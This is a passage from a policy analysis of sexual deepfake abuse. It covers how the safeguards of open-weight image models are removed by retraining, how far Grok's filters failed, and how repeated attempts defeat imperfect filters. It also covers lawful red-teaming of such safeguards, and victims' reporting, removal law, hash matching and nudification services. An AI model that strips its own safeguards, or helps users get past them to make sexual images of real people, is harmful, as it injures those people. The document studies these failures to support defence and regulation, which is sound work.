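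Concept removal may be harder to undo. *Video Deepfake Abuse* cites a 2025 method that withstood up to 2,500 steps (small adjustments to the model) of retraining on sexual images and left the model able to learn from harmless pictures. Such a limit makes misuse harder, but a patient user can keep retraining past it, then share the altered model or sell access to it. The number of people deterred from removing a safeguard therefore matters less than whether anyone removes it and how easily others can get the altered model.

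### Who should carry responsibility

*Video Deepfake Abuse* argues that misuse is a predictable result of developers' choices about training data and safeguards. On this view, a company that knows what people will do with its model should be held responsible for leaving out precautions. Similarly, Shultz and colleagues want the EU's new ban on nudification apps to cover the misuse of open-weight models too.

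Defenders of open release can reply that the person who makes the image is the wrongdoer, and that developers cannot be responsible for something they have no way to prevent. The filtering experiments support the second point. A law that held developers liable for every abusive image would in practice forbid publishing image models, and the public would lose their benefits. The Grok study, for example, used an open-weight model on its researchers' own computers, which avoided sending pictures of victims to another company. Defenders can also point out that many people have already downloaded older models, and no new duty will affect those copies.

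xAI and X made a similar argument about users in Canada, and the Commissioner rejected it because the companies developed the tool, hosted it and made it available for profit. That reasoning carries over only in part to a developer who publishes files and then has no further role.

The disagreement is largely about what a developer could reasonably have done. Liability for every misuse is hard to justify on this evidence, but a duty to take precautions before release is much easier to defend, since the developer alone chooses the training data and can test how quickly a modification undoes the model's safeguards. The case for this duty is strongest for video. People who make images can still use many older models, but a single model was used to make two thirds of the videos that Cui and colleagues found, so if one company delayed or withheld the files of a much better video model, it could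 affect a large share of future abuse.

### Testing a model's safeguards lawfully

A tester who makes a sexual image of a real person without consent has committed the abuse the safeguard is meant to prevent, which is a crime in England and Wales. Testers should take legal advice before they start and not assume that good intentions are a defence. Nobody should try to generate sexual images of children, whatever the purpose.

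For tests involving children, the glasses experiment is a good model because it never produces the illegal combination, yet still measures whether a safeguard can keep two concepts apart. For adults, a company can use photographs of volunteers who have agreed in writing to specific edits. This is a fair test of a flat rule against such edits, because the assistant can't know that the volunteers consented and should refuse anyway. The edits can stop at swimwear, because an assistant that puts a stranger in a bikini has already failed. A company testing its own product can avoid generating pictures altogether by recording only whether the filter would have blocked the request.

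Outsiders can study what users have already made public, as the Grok researchers did with an ethics board's approval, though the researchers acknowledge that their method probably broke X's rules. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked his organisation's research on the same problem. Independent audits like those X and xAI have accepted in Canada would avoid these obstacles, if the auditors publish what they count.

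An open-weight model needs a different test, because a perfect score for the unmodified model is almost no evidence of what people will do with it after release. Its developer should modify it as a hostile user would, using a harmless stand-in for the forbidden images, and report how much effort it takes to undo the safeguard. *Video Deepfake Abuse* finds little precedent for such tests.

### Measurements that mislead

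The four main measurements of Grok range from 65 percent down to 3 percent.

| Source | Period | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29 to January 8 | Images of anyone in a sexual pose, revealing clothing or suggestive fluids | 65% |
| AI Forensics | December 25 to January 1 | Images of people in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | January 1 to 7 | Images of women that an AI model judged sexual | At least 41% |
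| *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* | February 19 to March 27 | Conversations in which a user asked for a sexualized image of a real person and got one | 2.94% to 3.05% |

The only like-for-like comparison is between AI Forensics' own figures, which fell from 53 to about 10 percent. The first and last rows count different things, so they don't show that the restrictions cut abuse from 65 percent to 3.

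The 3 percent also does not measure how often Grok's safeguards failed. Refused requests produce no image and are not counted, so the 1,526 successes could have come from 2,000 attempts or from 100,000. Calculating a failure rate requires the number of attempts, which only the company has.

Even a true failure rate can sound reassuring when it shouldn't, because users try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

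*1 − (1 − r)ⁿ*

A filter that stops 99 percent of attempts gives a user about a 10 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, and a 95 percent chance in 299. Creţu and colleagues therefore measure security by the number of attempts an attacker needs, plus the time it takes to modify the model first. A company can make a mediocre filter fairly good by limiting attempts per account, but not if the model runs on someone else's machine.

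A percentage reduction can't be judged without the starting total. X told the Canadian Commissioner that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, and the Commissioner objected that nobody could tell what total had been halved. Counts of blocked requests are also hard to interpret, because they rise both when the filter improves and when more people attempt abuse.

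Counts of reports and removals depend on who notices the images. By March 6, X had removed 126 posts in response to reports from Canadian users, while Grok had produced millions of images worldwide. The number of cases a company refers to the authorities can be just as uninformative. Harrison Dupré writes that the American clearing house for child abuse reports found more than 90 percent of xAI's referrals useless because they lacked key information.

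## Judging reporting, removal and the blocking of copies

Once an image is online, a victim's protection depends largely on her own work. She has to find the image, decide to report it, reach the right form and make a claim that the platform accepts. The platform deletes the image and looks for copies only after she has done all this, and search engines may still list it afterwards. Removal statistics leave out everyone who gave up before making a report.

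### From discovery to a report

Victims usually learn of an image by chance. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, mention victims finding out through casual online searches, friends and strangers on the internet. Victims of continuing abuse may pay a service to keep looking for images.

The best figures on what victims do after the abuse come from the ten-country survey, in which Umbach and colleagues asked 3,189 victims of all forms of image-based sexual abuse about their most significant experience. Of these victims, 38.8 percent had reported it to the police, an online safety agency, a website or a search engine. Another 14.3 percent had told only someone such as a friend or relative, 30.9 percent had told nobody, and 15.9 percent preferred not to say.

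Only 36.3 percent of the victims who reported wanted the imagery taken down, while 32.5 percent wanted the perpetrator punished and 27.0 percent wanted emotional support. Since 38.8 percent of victims reported, about 14 in every 100 reported to have an image removed.

Some of the other 86 had nothing to remove, because the survey also covers threats and photographs that nobody shared. But 12.3 percent of all respondents, or about 54 in every 100 victims, said someone had posted, sent or shown an image of them. Even if all 14 were in this group, only about one in four of its members sought removal. The estimate is rough, because some people who declined to answer had probably made reports, and many images had presumably gone to private chats that no removal form covers.

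Victims' explanations suggest why so few came forward. A Danish woman was embarrassed and did not want anyone else to see the image, and reporting it would have meant showing it to someone. A Dutch woman believed she could do nothing because nobody had posted hers online.

For every action in the survey, more of the people who had tried it called it unhelpful than helpful. The most common action was confronting the perpetrator. These answers don't prove that removal fails, since a woman whose colleagues have already seen a picture may get it deleted and still feel that nothing improved. They also date from mid-2023, before the American and British deadlines for removal. Still, they are a reason not to treat a rise in reports as evidence that harm has fallen.

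The formula for harm prevented includes the share of cases a safeguard can reach. For removal on request, that share is around 14 percent of the victims in the survey who know about the image. If an equal number of victims don't know, the share drops to 7 percent of all victims. Better forms and publicity could raise the share among those who know, but wouldn't help victims who don't know the image exists.

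### Finding the form and describing the abuse

A victim may not recognise the reporting category she needs. Meta calls the abuse "non-consensual intimate imagery", while Google calls it "non-consensual explicit imagery" (Tech Policy Press, *Tools for Reporting Online Violence Are Broken*). In *Mapping the Burden*, Harlan, Jo and Crockett (2026) went through the reporting screens of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search as a victim would. They found the systems onerous and unclear, and most platforms kept a reported image visible while reviewing it. They also criticise designs that hide the image from the person who reported it but leave it visible to everyone else.

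Filling in a reporting form can itself be upsetting. Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 American victims between April and August 2025 for *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*. Reporting forced the victims to look at the abuse again and fit it into narrow categories. Platforms often denied that the complaint was legitimate, ignored it or penalised the person who had made it, and many of the victims eventually left platforms where they had friends and support. Interviews with 13 people who were willing to discuss their reports can't establish how often this happens, but they do show that a slow or dismissive response can add to the harm. The formula would miss that added harm if it counted only images.

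Platforms' new legal duties in the United States began on May 19, 2026. The online publication Indicator checked 16 platforms three times in the week before, and its article *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* reports that all except Apple's App Store had a reporting mechanism. Bluesky's required an account, which is an obstacle for a woman who has never used the site where someone posted her picture. Advertisements for paid removal services can also push the free forms down the search results.

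Software might help victims write reports. Falduti and Radu's *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation* (2025) presents a chatbot that asks short questions and drafts a report for both the platform and the police. It is meant to spare victims from describing the abuse on a blank page, which volunteers in an earlier simulation had found difficult. Three legal and police experts liked the drafts, but no victim has tested the tool. One expert, a police officer with 30 years' experience, doubted that platforms would act on the reports.

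### The audit of X

An experiment on X gives that doubt some support. Li, Zhang and their colleagues used AI to create 50 realistic nude images of people who do not exist, to avoid exposing real victims. They posted the images from ten accounts and tried to limit how many people saw them. They reported half under X's own policy on non-consensual nudity and half as copyright infringements under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that requires platforms to remove infringing material promptly. They then monitored the images for 21 days.

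X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours and temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted them. It removed none of the 25 images in the nudity group, and the accounts that had posted those images faced no consequences.

The difference is too large to be chance, but the true removal rate for nudity reports may not be zero. If X removed 10 percent of such images, a sample of 25 would still contain no removals about one time in 14. The experiment also covered only one platform, and moderators might have responded faster to an image that was spreading widely. In *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026), the lead researcher concludes that X responds to legal pressure and not to its own policies. The difference may also be partly due to X allowing consensual nudity, because a moderator must then judge whether the person agreed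 when handling a nudity report, but not when handling a copyright notice.

Copyright is a poor substitute for a removal right. The person who takes a photograph normally owns the copyright, so a woman may have a claim if somebody altered her selfie, but not if he altered a picture a friend took. She also has to give her full name and address to make it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) stress in *A Law of One's Own* that the law was meant to protect copyright holders, and the people in intimate images often don't hold the copyright.

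The two later checks of reporting forms, by Indicator and by Harlan and her colleagues, did not measure whether platforms removed anything. Repeating the original experiment under the new American law would be awkward, because a valid request must concern an identifiable person and invented people don't qualify. Helplines that file requests for real victims are better placed to test compliance. They could record when they sent each request, when the image disappeared and whether it came back.

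### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Congress passed in 2025, made it a federal crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, real or synthetic. Since May 19, 2026, it has also required platforms to offer a way to request removal. Within 48 hours of a valid request, a platform must delete the image and make reasonable efforts to find and delete known identical copies.

According to the National Law Review, the victim has to identify the image, declare in good faith that she did not consent to it, and provide contact details. She doesn't have to prove that the image is fake, because the law covers real and synthetic images alike. At least when dealing with platforms, victims therefore avoid the problem that troubled Stella, the Australian victim who couldn't think how to show that the body was not hers.

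The law covers public websites, apps and services that mainly host users' material or regularly publish non-consensual intimate images. Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act* lists social media, messaging, image and video sharing, and gaming among the services covered. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs the American helpline for victims, objects that the definition omits sites whose operators choose most of the content. Harlan and colleagues add that the duties of companies that only make image generators are unclear.

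The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the law. Shortly before the deadline, its chairman wrote to 15 companies, including Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and X, according to the FTC (2026). The agency also opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore requests or provide no way to make them. It then sent warnings to 12 nudification websites, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026). In its template for those letters, the FTC said that it had not formally determined that anyone had broken the law, but that violations could cost up to $53,088 each.

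Since then the agency has mostly worked on publicity. In September it published an alert, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), and in October it announced a December event for librarians, *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026). No penalty case was publicly known by early December. X now has a dedicated form that people in the United States can use without an account, and it promises in *US Take It Down Act* to remove images within 48 hours. That is better than three weeks of silence, but X already had a policy against such images when it ignored 25 reports of them.

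A 48-hour limit is also slow compared with how fast posts spread. Li, Zhang and their colleagues note that attention to online content peaks within about 30 hours. If a victim finds and reports an image one day after somebody posts it, a platform that takes the full 48 hours will remove it on the third day. By then, most viewers may already have seen it. Removal still protects her against later searches by employers, new partners and people she has yet to meet.

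### The objection about false notices

Anyone can falsely claim to be the person in a picture, or that the picture was not consensual. Tech Policy Press' *The TAKE IT DOWN Act is US Law* warns that abusive takedown requests could remove lawful sexual expression and discredit the law. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which supports victims, also criticizes the Act for having no safeguards against false complaints. The Act also protects platforms from legal claims over material they remove in good faith, so someone whose lawful post is removed may have no remedy.

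These rules give platforms a strong incentive to delete. If the FTC imposed the maximum penalty for one in every 1,000 valid requests that a platform ignored, ignoring a valid request would cost the platform about $53 on average. If keeping a post online is worth five cents to the platform, deleting it would then make financial sense whenever the chance that the request is valid exceeds about one in 1,000. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that the result is a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic, and she worries particularly about trans people, sex workers and political speech.

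The audit of X gives this objection some support. The researchers reported the images in the names of the fictional people in them, and X deleted 25 images and suspended five accounts even though the claimants did not exist. There is also a precedent. Li and colleagues describe how platforms responded to two 2018 American laws against online sex trafficking by banning or restricting legal sexual material as well.

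The incentive depends on enforcement, though, which Pfefferkorn expects to be uneven. She thinks platforms close to the Trump administration, X in particular, may face few consequences whatever they do. The law could therefore lead platforms that fear enforcement to delete too much and those that don't to delete too little. Outsiders can't tell which is happening, because the Act doesn't require companies to publish how many requests they receive, how many they grant or how many posts they later restore. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* urges them to add those numbers to their transparency reports.

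The risk of false notices is a good reason to offer an appeal, but a weak reason to delay hiding a reported picture. A platform can restore a lawful picture after hiding it for two days, but it can't make viewers forget an abusive one that stayed up that long. Hiding reported pictures first, reviewing them soon afterwards and restoring lawful ones on appeal would deal with much of the problem of false notices. Repeated false reports would still be a problem for people who earn a living from their pictures, so a platform also needs to penalise those who file them.

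### Deadlines in the United Kingdom and the European Union

The UK has adopted the same 48-hour limit. Harlan and her colleagues trace it to an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill, and by October 2026 Shultz and colleagues listed it among newly enacted rules. Shultz and colleagues found no fixed deadline in any of the three main EU laws relevant to the problem: the Digital Services Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of changes to the AI Act.

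A fixed 48-hour deadline is easier to enforce. Regulators in the US and UK can check whether an image was still online after 48 hours, while EU regulators have to argue that a particular delay was too long. For a woman whose classmate posts a picture of her on a large social network, the EU should probably adopt the same deadline.

The deadline would have much less effect on the sites that Shultz and colleagues examined, which are small and often registered or hosted outside the EU. The Digital Services Act requires only very large platforms and search engines to assess risks, so these sites only have to respond to notices. The GDPR already forbids processing someone's personal data to make a sexual deepfake, but enforcement usually starts with a complaint from the victim, who may not know the deepfake exists, and the operators are often anonymous. A site that ignores this clear prohibition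 is unlikely to respect a 48-hour limit, and the same applies in the United States and the UK.

### How hash matching works

Deleting one post does not remove copies of the picture elsewhere. Hash matching is supposed to spare the victim from reporting every copy, and it works in five steps.

1. A program converts the picture into a short string of digits, called a hash or fingerprint. The string is far too short to contain the picture itself.
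2. A platform can do this with an image it has already removed. An adult victim can also do it herself through StopNCII, a free service run by the British charity SWGfL. The calculation takes place on her own phone or computer, and only the fingerprint leaves it.
3. The service passes the fingerprint to the companies that take part.
4. Each company calculates fingerprints for new uploads and compares them with the list.
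5. If two are the same, or close enough, the company blocks the upload or sends it to a moderator.

An exact fingerprint changes completely when a single pixel does, so it matches only perfect copies. A perceptual fingerprint changes only slightly when the picture changes slightly, so a company can use it to recognise resized or reformatted copies. The company has to decide how many digits may differ between two fingerprints that it treats as a match. A higher limit catches more altered copies but risks blocking unrelated pictures. Li and colleagues regard the method as only a partial solution because edited versions can still escape it.

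The American law requires only reasonable efforts to find "known identical copies" and doesn't define "reasonable". A platform that used exact fingerprints could argue that it had complied even if resized copies stayed online. The FTC's guidance goes further. WilmerHale's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists tools to prevent re-uploading among the measures that platforms should maintain.

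Hash matching suits real photographs better than synthetic images. A woman whose former partner threatens to post a photograph she once sent him probably still has it, so she can submit its fingerprint before he posts anything. She can't do this with a synthetic image until the perpetrator sends it to her or she comes across it, and if he has only threatened to make one, the image doesn't exist yet.

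Hash matching also cannot stop anyone from making a new picture of the same woman, so Techdirt expects victims to have difficulty keeping up. At five minutes a request, reporting each of the more than 600 images in the thread about Hannah Grundy would take more than 50 hours. A moderator could delete the whole thread and close the account in a few minutes, so platforms should let victims report an account or a page as well as an image.

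The remaining limit is coverage, because fingerprints protect a victim only on services that check them. Indicator notes that many synthetic images circulate in private groups, through disappearing messages or on sites that don't intend to cooperate. Planners can expect hash matching to help victims most when their images spread between large platforms, and little when the images are on a forum that specialises in abuse.

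### Search results that outlive the images

A site's name may still appear beside a victim's name after the site is gone. Shultz and his colleagues searched 200 websites for members of the European Parliament in late September 2026, and their findings show how often this happens. The results for the 50 affected members fall into five categories, and a member can be in more than one.

| What the search led to | Members | Who could clear it |
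|---|---|---|
| A manipulated sexual image still online | 8 | The website |
| A page pairing the member's portrait or biography with a link to a nudification service | 22 | The website, though it shows no sexual image to report |
| A named page, source photos or a forum request | 11 | The website |
| A search record whose page nobody can find | 37 | The search engine |
| A search record from a site that authorities have seized | 26 | The search engine |

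The last two categories together include 46 of the 50 members, while only eight members had a manipulated image still online. A 48-hour removal rule would therefore leave most of these members' results unchanged, even if every site obeyed it. The records from seized sites, found for 26 members, are firmer evidence of past abuse than the results for the 37, because the researchers know which sites those records came from and that the sites are closed.

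In an earlier audit of national parliamentarians, Shultz found 47 records from one large deepfake site on Google more than a month after authorities had seized it. In the European Parliament search, nearly four months after the seizure, records from that site still appeared for ten members. The figure of 47 can't be used to estimate how many victims have this problem because it counts records, not people.

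The test also overstates what a casual searcher would see. The researchers used a version of Google search restricted to the websites on their list, whereas an employer searching for a name on ordinary Google might have to go through many results to reach one of these records. But the test does show that the records persist, and a determined harasser could find them the same way.

In the EU, victims can ask a search engine to delete such records, but only for one address and one person at a time. Shultz and his colleagues propose that search engines automatically drop every result from a site once authorities seize it. This is one of the measures that would take the least effort, because one decision would clear the records of everyone named on the site, including victims who don't know about them. It also avoids the problem of false notices, since the seizure has already taken the site's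 lawful pages offline.

A removal rule of this kind would not help the 22 members whose portraits appear next to links to nudification services. Those pages don't need to contain a sexual image, because a visitor can follow the link and make one. To protect these women, a safeguard has to stop the nudification service itself.

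## Judging action against nudification services and the companies that serve them

Nudification services are difficult to stop because their operators are hard to reach. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) names no company behind most of the sites it covers. It identifies only 14 companies, none of which had registered in a single country with transparent ownership. One of the busiest services had registrations in England and Belize and put its terms under Estonian law. Campaigners and regulators have therefore also put pressure on the companies that keep the services running.

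### What the services need from others

In March 2026 the Institute, a London-based research organisation, found 181 websites where a user could upload a photo of a real person and get a sexualized image or video back. It inspected 28 of them closely. Some of the 181 are general image editors or face-swap tools without effective safeguards, so not all of their roughly 40 million monthly visitors came to make sexualized content.

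Most of the sites rely on a few mainstream companies. Cloudflare, which speeds up websites and shields them from attack, served 104 of the 181, and the hosting company Vercel served another 28. The Institute does not suggest that these companies know what such customers sell, but each publication makes ignorance a weaker excuse. In July 2025, *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, by Lakatos and Mantzarlis, reported that Amazon or Cloudflare hosted or delivered content for 62 of 85 such sites, and that 53 let customers sign in with a Google account.

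If Cloudflare dropped all 104 sites, many would probably reappear with another provider, because their operators use standard tools that let them move quickly. The Institute also found at least 12 groups of sites that each seemed to share an operator. An operator with several sites still has others when one goes down, but anyone who identifies that operator can act against the whole group at once.

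Payment looks like a better target, since these are businesses. The Institute's software found the names of Square, Stripe and PayPal on 20 to 39 sites each, though that doesn't prove the companies process payments there. On some sites that researchers inspected by hand, the option to pay by card led to a cryptocurrency intermediary. At least four of the 28 accepted Telegram Stars, a currency that users of the messaging app buy through Apple's and Google's stores. One site with more than a million visitors a month recruited people to collect customers' money through their personal accounts on payment apps. These workarounds keep the services in business but probably lose them some customers, especially people who have never bought cryptocurrency.

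Advertising brings nudification services fewer visits than its visibility suggests. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) counted more than 25,000 advertisements for these services on Meta's platforms in 2025. Yet display advertising accounted for only 2.7 percent of the 161 million visits to the ten largest sites in the Institute's list between December 2025 and February 2026. Social media accounted for 3.6 percent, links on other websites for 16 percent and search engines for 25 percent. About 52 percent were direct visits, mostly by people who typed an address or used a bookmark. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* also describes a steady stream of repeat customers.

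Shares of visits understate how much advertising and search contribute to the use of these services, however. Someone who discovers a service through an advertisement and comes back ten times adds one visit to the advertising total and ten to the direct total. Search engines and advertising platforms therefore matter most for people who have never used a service. When the Institute searched for nudification apps on Google, Bing and Yahoo, links to them appeared on the first page of results, often in articles that ranked the "best" ones. Six AI chatbots, including Google's and Microsoft's, refused to list any. Google and Microsoft could apply the same policy to their search engines.

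The services also need a model. Indicator's reporters found in December 2026 that at least two of the ten largest sites sent photos to a model labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. This is some of the first direct evidence that nudification services run on open-weight models, but two sites are too few to tell how common this is. Services can also use closed models. The Tech Transparency Project, an American research group, tested a chat app that sent photos to xAI, Grok's developer, and returned a topless image of the woman pictured. Grok's own app refused similar requests. A company that sells access to its model therefore has to apply its safeguards to other developers' products as well as its own.

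### Removals from app stores

Repeated checks of the app stores give some evidence of what pressure achieved. The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises*, published on January 27, 2026, describes how testers searched for terms such as "nudify", uploaded AI-made pictures of clothed women, and tried to use the apps to undress them. They found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could show a woman nude or in minimal clothing. With 38 apps in both stores, the total was 64. Together these had 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue, of which the stores take up to 30 percent. Both stores already had rules against such apps. After publication, the group counted 27 removals by Apple and 31 by Google.

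The download counts don't measure abuse, because many people will have installed these apps to try on clothes or make a joke video. One of the apps was a dress-up app with more than 10 million downloads.

In April the Tech Transparency Project followed up with *Dangerous by Design*, which tested the top ten results for each of seven search terms in Apple's and Google's app stores. It found that 18 of 46 apps in Apple's store and 20 of 49 in Google's could digitally undress women. Both stores also showed ads for such apps and suggested search terms that led to more of them. Apple then removed another 15 apps and Google seven. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue still found such apps with its own searches in March, but the same searches returned none in June.

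The counts of 47, 18 and zero apps in Apple's store came from different searches, so they aren't directly comparable. The pressure did change some products. Two apps that had produced nude images in January produced nothing more revealing than a bikini in April. Developers who want to keep their apps in the store have a reason to make such changes, while website operators with no such relationship to protect have less.

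The June result covers only apps that people can find under obvious names. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores* reports that researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swap apps and found that 109 could produce synthetic intimate images. Stores would catch more of these apps if reviewers uploaded a test picture instead of relying on the app's description. Nobody has measured how many people switched to a website after losing access to an app. Similarly, counting the sites closed by lawsuits doesn't show what their customers did next.

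### What the EU has banned

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. They began to apply on December 2, 2026, and cover AI systems that produce realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

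A provider breaks the rule by offering a system intended to make such material. A provider of a general-purpose system also breaks it if users could foreseeably and repeatedly get such material and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent this or make it sufficiently unlikely. The regulation's examples include refusal training, filters and abuse detection, and providers must also correct reported misuse. A service meant to make nude images of consenting people needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent.

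Several things fall outside the ban:

- **Partial nudity.** Pictures that don't reveal intimate parts or show sexual activity are exempt. That leaves out many of the images that made Grok notorious, in which users put women into bikinis.
- **Private users.** Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up text, retains an exemption from users' obligations for people acting in a purely personal capacity. Someone who nudifies a colleague at home has to answer to criminal law instead.
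- **Suppliers.** The prohibitions apply to those who provide or use an AI system, so they put no direct duty on a company that merely hosts the website or processes its payments.

Koever (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, explains that anyone who deliberately modifies an open-weight model, for instance by removing its safeguards, is responsible for the result, which counts as a new system. This protects the original developer from liability for every misuse, but it shifts responsibility to people who may be anonymous.

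The AI Act sets the maximum fine for prohibited practices at €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower amount applies. Many nudification services could fall into that group, and 7 percent of annual turnover is less than one month's turnover. Losing access to customers would be a much greater threat to them than the fine.

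National authorities enforce the ban, and the European Commission's AI Office coordinates them. In Germany this falls to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, which has received more than 40 new positions for its AI work. It can readily contact a company with offices in Berlin, but to act against an anonymous operator with a company in Belize, it will probably need help from hosts, payment companies and search engines, which the ban doesn't bind.

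### A test on the first day

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most visited nudification websites were still reachable in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban began. The sites had received more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including 6.3 million from the EU. Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz, who ran the audits of parliamentarians, also uploaded a photorealistic AI-made picture of a person to ten sites. None rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing the person without payment, and six showed a nude image for free. The sites' main precaution seemed to be asking users to confirm that they had consent.

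The test shows that the largest services did not withdraw from the EU, although the regulation had been in force since July. Users could pass the consent check by ticking a box, and it is hard to see how that could count as demonstrating consent.

The person in the test picture doesn't exist, so undressing her was not itself a prohibited result. A service could claim that it would have blocked a photo of a real person. That is implausible, since it would have to tell a photorealistic fake from a photograph, but the test can't rule it out. Mantzarlis and Shultz argue that regulators need either full access to how the services process pictures or a lawful way to test them with photos that volunteers donate.

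The results also don't measure enforcement, because no authority could have completed a case on the first morning. The October visits came before the ban, so they are a useful baseline, and about one in six came from the EU. If that share falls over the coming year while visits from elsewhere hold steady, the ban is probably having an effect. Some Europeans will use software that makes them appear to be in another country, which would make the effect look larger than it is.

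A baseline is useful only if researchers keep counting the same sites. Indicator reported about 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October 2025. The Institute's figure for its own top ten works out at about 54 million a month the following winter, and the latest figure is 38 million. These figures are not reliable evidence that traffic rose fivefold and then fell by almost a third, because the lists are different and the Institute's includes more general tools.

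### Criminal offences in the United Kingdom

The government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* describes the UK's nudification offence, which covers making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply any tool or service that can generate intimate images of a person. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, according to the law firm Lawtons. That threatens an individual operator more than a fine on a company would, provided the police can find the operator and bring them before a British court.

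It is less clear how far the offence reaches beyond dedicated services. The factsheet's phrase "can generate" could be read as covering a mainstream assistant with weak filters, but Kingsley Napley (2026), another law firm, describes an offence aimed at software designed to strip clothes from images. The EU rule explicitly addresses mainstream assistants through its test of adequate safeguards.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) also creates a separate offence for tools made to generate child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence is a useful model for dealing with suppliers because a company that unknowingly stores such a tool for a customer commits no offence if it removes the tool promptly once it knows. Hosts therefore don't have to inspect everything, but they can't ignore a warning. An official copy of the Act from August 2026 marked this offence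 as not yet in force.

App stores remain a gap because, as the Institute for Strategic Dialogue points out, they don't have to carry out the assessments of illegal content that Britain's Online Safety Act requires of social media and search companies. The institute found that 163 of the 181 sites it studied were reachable from the UK on April 1, four weeks before the Crime and Policing Act became law. Repeating that count would be a simple first check on the effect of the new offence.

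### MrDeepFakes and the three forums

The best-known closure happened because a supplier cut off service. MrDeepFakes was a website where people shared sexual deepfakes, mostly of celebrities, and helped one another make them. It opened in 2018, a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake community, and many of that community's members moved there. On May 5, 2025, after seven years of bad publicity, it shut down, saying that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service.

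A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, by two Princeton researchers, uses data from November 2024 to September 2025 to examine what happened next on 4chan's board for adult requests and on two sexual-content forums it calls Website A and Website B.

Comparing activity before and after the two events would not be enough, because a forum may grow or shrink for other reasons. The researchers therefore used a method called synthetic control, which estimates what would have happened without the events. It works in four steps:

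1. Take the section of a forum that is devoted to fakes, and count its new posts each week.
2. Find other sections of the same forum, devoted to other kinds of sexual content, that the events should not have affected.
3. Combine those sections in whatever proportions best reproduce the fakes section's weekly numbers before the events. The mix might be 60 percent of one section and 40 percent of another.
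4. Follow the same mix after the events. The difference between the real section and the mix is the estimated effect.

To see whether chance could produce such a difference, the researchers repeated the procedure for each of the other sections as if it had been the affected one. They ranked the sections by how far each departed from its mix afterwards, relative to how closely the mix had matched it before. If the effect is real, the affected section should rank at or near the top.

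| Forum section | What the researchers counted | Average weekly difference | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and AI | Posts | +737 | 1 of 27 |
| Website A, fakes and AI | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 1 of 51 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 23 of 43 |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 8 of 48 |
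| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 |

Activity was at or above the expected level almost everywhere, and the two results in the middle of the rankings could easily be due to chance. The 4chan figure is the largest and most worrying. The researchers read the opening posts of 1,000 threads there and classed 86.1 percent as requests for synthetic sexual images, often of girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates. They conclude that the events moved activity between sites without reducing it.

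### How much the forum study proves

The data do show that neither event caused a visible drop on these forums. Whether the events caused the rise is much less certain.

The vote and the closure came a week apart, so the method can only estimate their combined effect. If the closure sent 1,000 extra posts a week to Website A and fear of the law prevented 263, the net increase would still be 737. The law may therefore have deterred some people, but not enough to outweigh whatever was increasing activity.

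On Website A the increase began in mid-March, about six weeks before the vote. The researchers moved their starting date back to March 16, when websites had to complete risk assessments under the UK's Online Safety Act, and found a similar difference of 763 posts a week. They suggest that users may have anticipated the new rules. A simpler explanation is that AI tools were getting better and easier to use. Better image generators would increase posts in a section for fakes but not in one for photographs of celebrities, so with this method, that growth would look like an effect of the events.

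The size of the increase also points to growth. An earlier team counted 48,734 posts by 1,880 contributors on MrDeepFakes, or roughly 130 posts a week over seven years. Website A alone gained more than five times as many posts a week. It also gained about 2,550 extra newly active contributors over the 23 weeks after the vote, more than the earlier team counted on MrDeepFakes. Some of these contributors may be counted twice, because the researchers treated anyone who returned after two months of silence as new, and people who only watched videos on MrDeepFakes may have started to post elsewhere. Even so, people moving from the closed site can hardly account for most of the increase.

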